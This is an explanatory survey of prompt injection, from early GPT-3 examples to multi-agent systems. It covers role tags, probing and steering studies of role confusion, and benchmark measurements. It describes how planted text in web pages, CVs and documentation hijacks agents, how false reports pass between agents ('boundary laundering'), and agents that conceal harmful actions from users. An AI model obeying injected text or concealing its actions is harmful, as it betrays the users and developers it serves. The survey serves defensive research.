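# Prompt injection, from a single language model to systems of several agents

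## What prompt injection is and how one model's output becomes another's input

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. The attacker puts an instruction into material that the model should only process, such as a web page to summarise or an email to sort, and the model follows it as if the developer or the user had given it. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software vulnerabilities, lists prompt injection as the top risk to AI agents (Weng, Feng and colleagues, *ARGUS*, 2026). It has no accepted fix, and OWASP's Ariel Fogel was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, 2026).

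An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or code execution, to carry out a task. An injected instruction can make a plain chatbot give a strange answer, but it can make an agent send money or forward a mailbox. Developers also connect agents in multi-agent systems, where one agent's report becomes part of another's input. An instruction injected through a web page can then affect an agent that never opened the page.

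### The translation example and the name

The standard example of prompt injection dates from September 2022 and is harmless. Riley Goodside asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that continued whatever text it received, to translate some English text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions above and produce a joke phrase instead. A human translator would have translated the instruction, but GPT-3 printed the joke phrase. Goodside then added a warning that the text might contain trick directions, which the model must not follow, and GPT-3 printed the joke phrase again.

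A day later, the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and explained why the trick mattered outside a demonstration. Companies were building products on GPT-3 by appending whatever the customer typed to a fixed request, and the model received both as one piece of text. Within days, people had a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which answered any post about remote work, posting gibberish and threats to overthrow the president.

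Others had noticed the flaw earlier. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made the report public on 22 September. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, also dates Jon Cefalu's private report to May and Goodside's public one to September. The phrase "prompt-injection attack" also appeared in a tweet that May, but Willison's post popularized it.

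### One stream of text, with labels in it

Current models receive more structured input than GPT-3 did. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, defines the input as a list of messages, each with a role that names its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. The model's own earlier replies have the role "assistant", and anything a program returned, such as a search result, has the role "tool". The application sets these roles, and the model has no control over them.

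Before the model reads the messages, software converts them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Special tokens called role tags mark off one message from the next. The tokens the model reads before it writes make up its context window, which holds instructions, conversation and retrieved documents together. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe what the model sees as "a single stream of text", partitioned into roles. A role tag is thus part of the stream that the model takes into account, and it does not physically separate a web page from the developer's instructions.

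The tags serve the instruction hierarchy, an intended ranking of authority among sources. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Instruction Hierarchy* that models were easy to attack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's. Their ranking put system messages first, then user messages, then the model's own outputs, and tool outputs last. The model should still follow a lower-ranked request if it fits the developer's purpose. For example, a car-sales bot should comply if a customer asks it to speak Spanish, but not if the customer tells it to become a gardening helper.

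Wallace and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo this distinction with two kinds of training example. In the first, they split a compound request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher-ranked one, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They treated all instructions found on web pages as conflicting. The trained model resisted attempts to extract its system message 63% better by their measure, and it also resisted kinds of attack absent from the training data, but it refused some harmless requests. These results are from 2024 and the model is now old, so the numbers matter less than the method of teaching a model the ranking through examples.

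Some of that learning is unplanned. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much modern training data consists of logged conversations in which the assistant nearly always does what the system message asks. A model trained on enough of these conversations will favour system text. But a learned preference can fail on text unlike anything in training, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its specification.

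In a change from 2024 that matters for systems of several agents, OpenAI's 2025 ranking puts tool messages and assistant messages together at the lowest level, called "No Authority", along with quoted or untrusted text inside any other message. Instructions at that level count only if a higher-ranked source has delegated authority to them.

### How an agent reads and acts

An agent runs in a loop. At each step, the model receives the task, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier actions (Dong, Lu and colleagues, *The Claws in Plain Sight*, 2026). It then writes either a reply or a tool call, which names a tool and gives the values it needs, such as a recipient and a message. The surrounding program executes the call and appends the result to the conversation as a tool message. The model then reads the whole conversation again and writes the next step. The loop ends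 when the model returns control.

Everything the agent has read so far can therefore influence what it does next. Weng and colleagues write this as

a_t = π(q, C_t)

where q is the user's request, C_t is all the material the agent has observed up to step t, π is the agent's way of choosing, and a_t is the action it chooses. The attacker never touches q. It is enough to alter one item in C_t so that the agent picks a materially different action.

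An agent that ignored every instruction in C_t to avoid injection would fail at many tasks. In an example from Weng and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay the latest electricity bill. The request contains no amount or account number, so the agent has to take both from the bill. An agent asked to do what Alice wanted in her email can't do it if it treats the email purely as data. Wallace and colleagues similarly concede that a model that never followed instructions in lower-ranked text would be safe from injection but much worse at its job. The agent must take some details of an action from outside text but not others, and nobody has written down a general rule for telling them apart.

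Outside text enters the loop through retrieved documents and tool results. Weng and colleagues also list the agent's stored memories, the descriptions of its tools, installed "skills" (packages of ready-made instructions) and messages from other agents.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Goodside's example is direct prompt injection, in which the person using the model types the injected text. The victim is usually the developer, as when a customer gets a shop's chatbot to drop its restrictions or recite its confidential instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will read later, and the victim is typically a user who has done nothing unusual.

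Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that researchers had until then assumed that the attacker was the person talking to the model. Search assistants had just made that assumption obsolete, because they read web pages written by strangers. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they had built around GPT-4. Retrieved text could change what an application did and which other services it called, so they compared processing such text to running arbitrary code. Their demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attack works but not how often.

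Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection. A jailbreak tries to get a model past the safety behaviour its maker trained into it, for instance to make it write something it would normally refuse to. It need not involve a third party or a developer's instruction to override. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his test, under which an attack is prompt injection only if an application has joined trusted and untrusted text.

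Not everyone follows that usage. OWASP and MITRE, an American research organisation that catalogues attack techniques, both class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar Security sells protection against such attacks and so has a reason to care about the labels. But its complaint is fair, because a product that advertises "prompt injection protection" may have been built for either problem. The difference matters particularly for agents, because an injected instruction can be to do something ordinary, such as forward an email, that no safety training would teach a model to refuse.

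### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. A careless program builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, such as a username. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the intended command early and start another that might delete the table of users.

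Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap for a username, say, and supplies the username separately. The database then treats the username as a value whatever characters it contains. In his 2022 post naming prompt injection, Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions in one input and data in another. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a model with separate fields for the two, and that instructions in the data field still worked on it. Four days after that post, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022), Willison wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection!" By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that separate parameters looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

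On 8 December 2025 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against comparing the two attacks. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, wrote it after noticing that experienced web-security people kept assuming the lessons of SQL injection would carry over. On the surface the two attacks are very similar, because in both of them data ends up acting as an instruction. In prompt injection, for example, a candidate might hide a sentence asking for approval in a CV, and the model scoring it for a recruiter treats that sentence as an instruction.

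The comparison with SQL injection fails when it comes to the fix. Parameterised queries work because a database treats commands and values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. In the NCSC's account, marking the data, training the model to prefer real instructions and scanning for attacks all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the model itself does not make. David C therefore prefers a comparison with another old idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so it is more sensible to limit the damage it can do when confused.

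Wallace and colleagues had started from nearly the same analogy but reached a hopeful conclusion. They argued that language models should give different inputs different privileges, since operating systems and databases had solved their problem that way. Both views can be right, because training can make a model follow injected instructions less often, possibly much less often, even though no part of the model guarantees that it never will. David C states the pessimistic case more strongly in some places than in others. In the post's summary, David C writes that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. Elsewhere in the post, David C argues outright that the risk can't be mitigated, and tells security teams to expect a residual risk that no product can fully remove. David C bases the argument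 on how the models work and gives no rate at which attacks succeed.

### Five features behind the attack

Five features of models, agents and attackers account for most of what goes wrong in a single agent.

1. Instructions and data share one channel. The model reads one sequence of tokens and has no separate input for text that must never act as a command.
2. The model infers the source of a text from its wording. A passage that sounds like a user can get a user's treatment even when its tag marks it as a web page, an error that Ye and colleagues call role confusion.
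3. Trust varies with where text appears. Training makes models give system and user messages more weight than tool output. As *When Context Gets Root* observes, this makes correct labelling a security requirement, because a privileged tag lends its influence to whatever the application puts inside it.
4. The agent holds tools and private data. The NCSC's advice is to assume the worst case, in which an injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the model can call.
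5. The attacker can try repeatedly. There are endless ways to rephrase a request, so blocking known phrases achieves little, and an attacker can keep adjusting until something works. David C expects attackers to need several attempts and recommends logging failed tool calls for that reason.

The shared channel is part of the model's architecture, so deployers cannot remove it. They do choose the tools and data, and how each piece of text is tagged. Both choices come up again whenever someone connects one agent to another.

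### Several agents and the boundary between them

In the simplest multi-agent system, the agents work in a fixed order. One collects documents, another summarises them, a third drafts a reply, and ordinary code passes each output along. In the other common arrangement, an orchestrator agent divides up the task, hands the parts to subagents and decides what to do with their answers. Here the control flow, meaning the choice and order of actions, depends on what the orchestrator reads. Some arrangements are looser, such as two agents that negotiate for different owners. All of them have an agent boundary, the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input.

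Suppose an office manager asks an orchestrator to find and book a caterer for a staff lunch. The orchestrator can use the company's email and payment card. It sends a subagent, which can only browse the web, to compare three caterers. One caterer has added an instruction to its website for AI systems to recommend it above the others.

The subagent reads that line as tool output, which has the lowest authority of any input. It might ignore the line, or mention in its report that the site contains a suspicious instruction. It might also comply and write that this caterer is clearly the best of the three. If it complies, the orchestrator sees only a paragraph by its own subagent, without the website's line or any provenance, the record of where a claim first came from. If the orchestrator makes the booking, it pays without ever having seen the injected text, relying on a subagent that had no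 power to make payments.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, covers how much authority a subagent's report has over the orchestrator. A Claude orchestrator acts as the operator (Anthropic's term for the business that builds on the model) or user of its subagents, so they should generally follow its instructions. The orchestrator should treat whatever the subagents send back like a search result or a shared document, and treat any instructions in it as information.

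The rule is sensible but leaves two gaps. First, subagents take instructions from the orchestrator, so an injection that takes control of the orchestrator can reach every subagent as instructions from its legitimate superior. Second, the rule covers instructions that subagents send back, but the subagent's report about the caterer contains a false statement and no instructions. The orchestrator can't simply ignore such statements, because it relies on subagents for information. The document also describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, so experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

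When agents run in a fixed order, the developer has to choose a role tag for each report, and it is easy to choose one that gives the report too much authority. OpenAI defines the user role as covering end users and also as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Wallace and colleagues advised developers of summarising tools to put the task in the system message and the third party's text in the user message, which is better than mixing the two. But a developer who passes one agent's report to the next as a plain user message, without marking it as quoted or untrusted, gives the whole report a user's authority, including any text that came from a stranger's web page. This is called boundary laundering: text that one agent treats as untrusted reaches the next as a trusted instruction.

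Of the five features, only the shared channel must persist at an agent boundary, since the receiving model also reads a single stream. The other four may persist, weaken or grow. A subagent's rewriting may remove the commanding tone that makes an injection effective, or it may turn a crude line on a website into prose that reads like a colleague's. A report may arrive with less authority than a user's message or with just as much. Giving the web to one agent and the payment card to another keeps the card away from the agent most exposed to strangers, provided that the agent with the card does not accept the other's reports unchecked. An attacker facing two models in a row has to get past both, but a system with ten agents reading outside material also offers ten places to try.

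## Measurements inside the model: how it judges who is speaking

When a model follows an instruction on a web page, its reply doesn't show why. The model may have classified the text as a user's request, or it may have correctly classified it as web content and followed it anyway. To tell these failures apart, researchers examine the numbers a model computes while it reads. Ye and colleagues argue that the cause is role confusion, meaning that the model judges who is speaking by how the text sounds instead of by its tag.

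### How a role probe works

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called its hidden state, which depends on the token and everything before it. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on hidden states. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token has some property. A probe this simple can succeed only if the hidden state holds the information in a fairly direct form.

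Ye and colleagues trained their probe for roles on 250 passages of web text that belonged to no conversation. In ordinary conversations, text inside user tags tends to consist of questions and requests, so a probe trained on them might learn to detect questions instead of the effect of the tags. The team made five copies of each passage and wrapped each copy in the tags of a different role. The roles were system, user, tool, assistant and the private reasoning that many models write before they answer. Because the copies have identical words, only the tag can explain a consistent difference between their hidden states. The team left the tags themselves out of the training data, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes the hidden states of the words after it. They also added filler so that the probe could not infer a token's role from its distance from the start.

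For a token t with hidden state h_t, the probe computes

P(r | h_t) = exp(w_r · h_t + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h_t + b_s)

where r is a role, w_r and b_r are the weights learned for that role, and the sum runs over all the roles. Ye and colleagues call the result for the user role the token's "Userness" and name the other scores in the same way. The score for a passage is the average over its tokens. A user score of 85% describes how the passage looks inside the model, and is not the chance that the model will obey it.

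The team accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web text and identified the roles in real conversations with correct tags, which were not in its training data.

### Wording outweighs the tag

Ye and colleagues first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. With correct tags, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's messages scored 3% and the model's replies 5%. When they deleted every tag, the reasoning still scored 83%, whereas a probe that detected only tags should have found nothing. Finally, they put the whole conversation inside user tags, and the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

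The probe had learned only how a tag changes hidden states, so the second result means that reasoning-like wording changes them in much the same way. The third result shows whether the tag or the wording has the stronger effect when they conflict. The team repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, putting all the text inside tool tags, as when an agent reads a web page.

| Model | User's text in user tags: user score | User's text in tool tags: user score | Model's own replies in tool tags: assistant score |
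|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 90.4% |

The last two columns would be near zero if the tags alone determined who the model takes to be speaking. Ye and colleagues write that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's hidden states. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because the tool tag did lower the user score by between 3 and 12 points, though wording had a much larger effect.

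### From the score to the success of an attack

Misjudging the source of a text matters little unless it affects how the model behaves. Ye and colleagues looked for a connection in two experiments, each of which varied how a text came across while keeping its main content the same.

The first experiment added text to each of 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The text imitated a trusted role and argued for compliance. Another language model then reworded it to make the same argument without imitating the role. Average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning score of the added text fell from 79% to 29%. The imitation had scored higher than the model's genuine reasoning, which averaged 68%. Across all 626 attempts, the success rate was 9% in the group with the lowest scores and 90% in the group with the highest.

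The second experiment was closer to ordinary indirect injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page containing a command to upload a file of secrets. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came in 212 versions that suggested different sources. Over 1,000 trials, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The team measured the score before the model began its response.

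The probe's score strongly predicted whether an attack succeeded, even in a regression that held the suggested role constant (coefficient 6.01, standard error 1.30). A rise of 0.1 in the score, which runs from 0 to 1, multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8. The probe therefore measures something beyond the suggested role, so its score was not predictive merely because the versions that suggested a user happened to be better attacks.

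### Perceiving the source and memorising attacks

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injected command. With role perception, the model identifies the command as tool output, which has no authority, and ignores it however it is phrased. With attack memorisation, the model refuses because the command matches a pattern from training, such as a request for a file of passwords.

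A model can refuse a familiar attack either because it correctly identifies where the text comes from or because it remembers similar attacks from training. If it relies on memory, it is vulnerable to any phrasing its training missed, whereas identifying the source doesn't require having seen the phrasing before. Ye and colleagues think current models rely on memory. They cite models from late 2025 that scored almost perfectly on fixed benchmarks but failed nearly every time against people who kept adjusting their attacks.

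The probes show that perception is weak, but they don't measure memorisation. The paper infers memorisation because it considers only two explanations, and there is at least one more. A model might refuse to upload a password file because uploading files has nothing to do with summarising a page. That judgement could work on new wording even if the model couldn't tell who wrote the command. It would help less when the injected command resembles the user's task, as in the caterers example.

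Suspicion also has a drawback as a defence. A model that can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation can resist the imitation only by relying less on all such text, including its own. Ye and colleagues report on their project page that the leading closed models now mostly resist this test, apparently by treating their own reasoning as suspect. Charles Ye, posting as charlescye on the forum LessWrong, suspects that heavy training against attacks causes this suspicion and makes a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to what it will do. The evidence for his view is anecdotal so far.

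A model can also recognise the danger of an injection and still fail to resist it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites a study of Qwen3-8B by Jianshuo Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 steps at which a probe had detected an injection. In 47% of them, the model's output explicitly identified the risk, but the model still took no defensive action. Role confusion can't fully explain those failures, at least in that small model.

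Gupta and Tembey's own experiment distinguishes recognising an injection from being influenced by it. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and compared five ways of reading a model's internal state. They measured each by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their adapted role probe reached 0.82 and 0.80 on attacks that succeeded, but 0.63 and 0.76 on attacks that failed. PIShield, a detector trained to tell whether an injection is present, did better on failed attacks than on successful ones. A blatant injection may be easy for the model to recognise and reject, while a successful one can be detected from how much authority the text seems to have.

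This indirectly supports Ye and colleagues' account on models they had not tested. The support is indirect because Gupta and Tembey measured how much the injected text resembled system messages, whereas the original agent experiment measured resemblance to user messages. A method that tracks how much the model's attention shifts to the untrusted text scored higher still, at 0.95 and 0.89.

### When the system message and the user disagree

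*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two legitimate sources a model obeys when they conflict. The paper uses 41 pairs of instructions that no reply can satisfy together, such as answering in JSON, a data format, and answering in plain prose. One instruction goes in the system message and the other in the user message, and code checks which one the reply follows. Each of the eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the share of replies that followed the system message ranged from 10%, for Llama-3.1-8B, to 96%.

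To isolate the effect of the system message, the team also put both instructions in one user message. Compared with that baseline, Gemma-4-31B followed an instruction 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system message, and gpt-oss-20b 20 points more often. Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often.

Probes trained on the hidden state just before the reply could predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best probe was right 97% of the time, with both outcomes weighted equally. Predictions based only on which conflict it was and how the instructions were phrased were right 80% of the time, so the hidden state added 17 points. The gain was similar on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

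Both studies find that the hidden state predicts the outcome before the model writes anything, and that a privileged tag guarantees little. They seem to disagree about whether tags matter at all, since tags barely affected gpt-oss-20b in the gardening test but the system message had a clear advantage here. Differences in design explain much of this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues put similar instructions in both places, so the wording didn't favour either source and the tag could affect the result. Ye and colleagues used wording that directly conflicted with the tag.

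The probes also measure different things. One estimates who seems to be speaking, and the other estimates whose instruction will win. A model's internal state can clearly indicate the winner even when the model has misjudged the speakers, so the 97% doesn't show that Llama perceives roles correctly. Ye and colleagues tested how the two are related in a small experiment on gpt-oss-20b. Across 160 conflicts, the balance between system and user scores predicted whether the user's instruction would win with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.74, against 0.59 for a prediction from length alone. Perceived role therefore explains part of the outcome, but much of it remains unexplained.

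A larger study, which measured only behaviour, supports the same conclusion. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the wording of instructions fixed and changed only their position, their role tag and the line of text introducing them. They collected almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open models, most of which they ran with reasoning both on and off. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, they sent an operator's policy first, either as a real system message or as a user message with a line naming the operator. In all 26 configurations, the models followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often when it was a real system message, by 6 to 49 points. A plain sentence about the source thus had more effect than the official tag. Position also had large effects, and the gpt-oss models still followed the privileged message in most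 of the conflicts in which they acted.

### Whether role confusion is the cause

A probe finds information in a hidden state but doesn't show that the model uses it. Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, compares the probe to a thermometer, which can identify who is ill, although cooling it cures nobody. The wording of a text may change both the role score and the model's compliance without either causing the other.

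Mogford reran the first experiment on gpt-oss-20b with 16 harmful prompts, got results in the same direction, and then tried to settle the question by steering. In steering, a researcher adds a chosen direction v to the hidden state,

h → h + αv

with α setting the strength, while the text stays the same. Raising or lowering the reasoning score this way barely changed how often attacks succeeded. That looked like evidence against role confusion until Mogford ran a control, steering along a direction built specifically to separate successful attacks from refusals. It barely worked either, so the set-up could not have detected a real effect.

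Next Mogford copied whole stretches of hidden states from the reworded text into a run with the original imitation. Success dropped from 75% to 25%, but a random disturbance of the same size lowered it just as much. Mogford left the question open but noted two signs against the causal account. About 95% of the internal difference between the two texts lay outside the directions the probe reads, and the probe's score no longer predicted success among texts of the same style.

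Ye, replying as charlescye, agreed that the probe's directions are measurements taken downstream of the true cause. Ye's causal argument rests on the agent experiment, which kept the command fixed and varied only its surroundings. Anything that raised both the user score and the success rate would therefore have to respond to real role tags, respond to a false suggestion of a role, and influence compliance. Ye considers anything that does all three to be role perception or part of it. Ye conceded that the experiment with reworded text is harder to interpret, because rewording changes many things at once.

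The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the text around a command affects compliance only through the model's judgment of who is speaking. That text might also make the command more conspicuous or less like the attacks used in training, and any list of such confounders could be incomplete.

Better evidence came from *Steering role confusion*, a project from CAMBRIA, a July 2026 research programme. Its participants gave gpt-oss-20b the same command in two settings, one suggesting that it came from a user and the other that it came from a tool. They subtracted the average hidden states in the tool setting from those in the user setting to get a direction from tool-like to user-like. Adding this direction to the command's hidden states in the tool setting raised attack success from almost zero to nearly 80%. Steering the opposite way reduced success to almost zero. They ran 50 trials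 at each steering strength, without changing any text.

This result is the most direct sign that something close to perceived role drives compliance. It covers only one model and one kind of attack, and doesn't include attacks that imitate reasoning. The direction also captures any other differences between the two settings, so it may not reflect role alone.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) show in *Readable Before Actionable* why such a result might not generalise. They probed for a command's role, meaning whether the model was to carry it out or summarise it, while keeping its wording the same and varying the quotation marks independently of that role. On Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probe reached an AUROC of about 0.92 even when they reversed the link between quotation marks and role. These models therefore represent the difference between instructions and data, at least when an honest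 request states it and nothing in the text imitates another role.

The signal could be read at earlier layers than those where changing it affected the model's choice of tool. Yu and colleagues replaced the component of Qwen's hidden state along the role direction with the same component from a run that needed a different tool. At layers 8 to 16, this never changed which tool the model chose. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82% to 98% of cases. The later layers are therefore sensitive to that direction, but this doesn't establish how an undisturbed model uses it.

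Editing along the same role direction had almost no effect on realistic attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks with planted injections, some of them set in the workplace chat program Slack. Attack success stayed near its usual 34.6%, whereas a direction derived from successful and failed attacks in that same setting reduced it to 21.2%. Directions also transferred badly. One derived from simple tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through tool output from 85% to 15% but made little difference to attacks through Slack or an agent's stored memories. If a single internal variable for "who is speaking" controlled compliance everywhere, directions should have transferred better.

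### Which models researchers could probe

Probing requires access to hidden states, so outsiders can do it only on models with published weights. The four models that Ye and colleagues probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and most of the others in these studies were smaller. Ye and colleagues also tested attacks on closed OpenAI models from 2025, but could observe only whether the attacks worked. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the strongest models of late 2026 identify roles more accurately or have just learned to recognize more attacks.

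Much of the causal work also uses gpt-oss-20b, whose internal representations of roles may be unusually easy to read. Ye and colleagues found a strong linear separation between user and assistant text in every model they tested. Fewer models clearly separated reasoning text, and gpt-oss-20b separated all the roles especially well.

### What this predicts for a message from another agent

None of these studies probed a message that one agent had sent to another, so the consequences for multi-agent systems are predictions. A closely related measurement is in the last column of the table above, where each model's own replies still scored 85% to 98% as assistant text when placed inside tool tags. If an orchestrator and its subagent run on the same model, and the developer correctly tags the subagent's report as tool output, the orchestrator should still represent most of that report as its own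 output.

How the orchestrator would act as a result is unknown. OpenAI's rules give assistant messages no more authority than tool messages, but Ye and colleagues describe the assistant tag as marking text that the model can trust and continue from. An orchestrator might therefore check such a report less carefully than a web page. No comparable measurement exists for agents running on different models, because the team tested each model on replies it had written itself.

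Many developers may not use the tool tag at all. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a study of cooperation between agents, describes sending each agent's messages to the other under the user role as the most straightforward method. That choice allows boundary laundering, and both the tag and the wording of any request in the message then make it look like it came from the user. The study added a prefix naming the other agent. The results of Laddha and colleagues suggest that such a label could have a real effect, but it is ordinary text and does not guarantee who wrote the message.

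If a subagent's rewriting removes the wording that made an injected command sound like a user, the command's user score should fall, and so should its chance of success. The drop from 61% to 10% after rewording is encouraging, although that rewording was deliberate and a subagent's summary would remove such wording only incidentally. The summary may also no longer resemble any attack the orchestrator saw in training, and an orchestrator that depends on memorised patterns would then lose its protection. Experiments are needed to show which effect is larger, and the poor transfer that Yu and colleagues found is a reason to run them on agents' messages directly instead of extrapolating from web pages.

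Role confusion is least useful for explaining the favourable report on the caterer, which contains no command, so its danger does not come from a high user score. Ye and colleagues speculate, but have not tested, that an enthusiastic product page could make a model more enthusiastic and more likely to recommend a purchase, even if the page contains no instruction. If they are right, the subagent could pass on the caterer's sales pitch as its own opinion.

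## Attack tests on single agents: controlled comparisons and public competitions

Anyone who can run an agent, even on a closed commercial model, can attack it and count how often the attack works. Most of the evidence on prompt injection consists of such counts. The usual measure is the attack success rate, or ASR, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

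Each study uses its own definitions of a success and an attempt, and the choice of definitions can change the result severalfold.

### What a rate counts

The attack success rate in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a public competition, depends heavily on the denominator. Participants tried an attack on an agent, watched what it did, and decided whether to submit the attack for judging. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by attempts, which gives 3.2%, while dividing by submissions would have given 12.8%.

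Other studies leave out attempts in which the agent never saw the injected text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Inject Matters*, do this, so their rates are conditional:

P(success) = P(agent reads the text) × P(success | agent reads the text)

They report the last factor, which is the right one for studying how a model reacts to an injection but can overstate the danger in practice. In their coding tests, an agent running on Gemini-3.1-Pro was highly susceptible to text in two documentation files, but it opened those files in under 5% of its runs.

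The definition of success varies just as much. In the Arena, an attack usually succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, so its official rate was 8.5%, just over half of what it would have been without the concealment requirement.

The program that runs the model, often called the harness, also affects the results of injection tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the same point about hacking tests, where the tools, the prompt and the number of permitted steps all change the score. In two of their three sets of tests, Guo and colleagues ran Claude models on Anthropic's agent software and the other models on OpenAI's, so the gap between Claude and the other models in those sets may partly reflect the software.

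A rate of 2% in one study and 20% in another could thus describe equally secure agents. Comparisons within one study are more informative, because the tasks and checks stay the same while one thing changes.

### The same text in different places

Guo and colleagues changed only where the injected text appeared. They built 30 long tasks by joining or extending tasks from existing benchmarks, so that an agent would read many kinds of material during its assigned work. The tasks covered coding, everyday tool use and office workflows, and had 36 places where text could be injected, including source files, calendar entries, web pages and chat messages. The 24 attacker goals ranged from listing the files on a computer to transferring money. Scripts checked whether each attack had succeeded, so the results don't depend on another language model's judgment.

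An agent running on GPT-5.4 obeyed the same text 2.6 times as often, on average, when it appeared in a project's documentation as when it appeared in the project's code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect, because agents behave as if some regions of their environment deserve more trust than others, even though the instruction hierarchy ranks all these files equally as tool output.

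Almost all of the extra successes in documentation came from two of the seven coding goals, listing files and adding a function open to SQL injection. For the other five, which included copying or deleting a system file, the simple average success rate was about 2% in documentation and 3% in code and data files. The location seems to matter when the requested action could pass for ordinary development work, but hardly at all when the model would refuse or disregard the action anyway.

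Guo and colleagues checked whether their results had simpler explanations. An agent might react more strongly to whatever it reads first or last, so they had GPT-5.4 read the four sources for one office task in all 24 possible orders. Over 1,440 runs, the attack success rate ranged from 3.5% to 6.8% depending on when the agent reached the injection, with overlapping confidence intervals. Longer files had slightly lower rates, but the trend was weak and could easily be due to chance. Task length mattered more. Attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time in single coding tasks and 10.7% in tasks made of four or five parts, so short benchmark tasks may overstate the rate for an agent doing a long job.

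Sources that misled one model often had less effect on another. Guo and colleagues inferred trust from behaviour and did not look inside the models. Role confusion is one possible cause. A simpler one is that documentation often contains legitimate instructions, such as how to set up a project, and a coding agent that ignored them would do its job badly.

For comparison, they also placed the same text at the end of the user's request. GPT-5.4 then carried out four of the seven coding goals every time and two more about two-thirds of the time. An outside attacker can't normally write there, but boundary laundering can give outside text a similar position, and this result shows how harmful that could be. None of the 36 places was a message from another agent, so these tests leave open how much trust such a message gets.

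### Ignored attacks and refused attacks

An attack can fail because the agent ignores the injected instruction and continues its task, explicitly refuses the instruction, or tries to carry it out and fails. Guo and colleagues measured how often each happened in the tool-use tests, counting only failures in which the agent had read the injected text. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ignored the instruction in 81.3% of these failures, refused it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry it out in 18.0%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and refused it in 33.2%.

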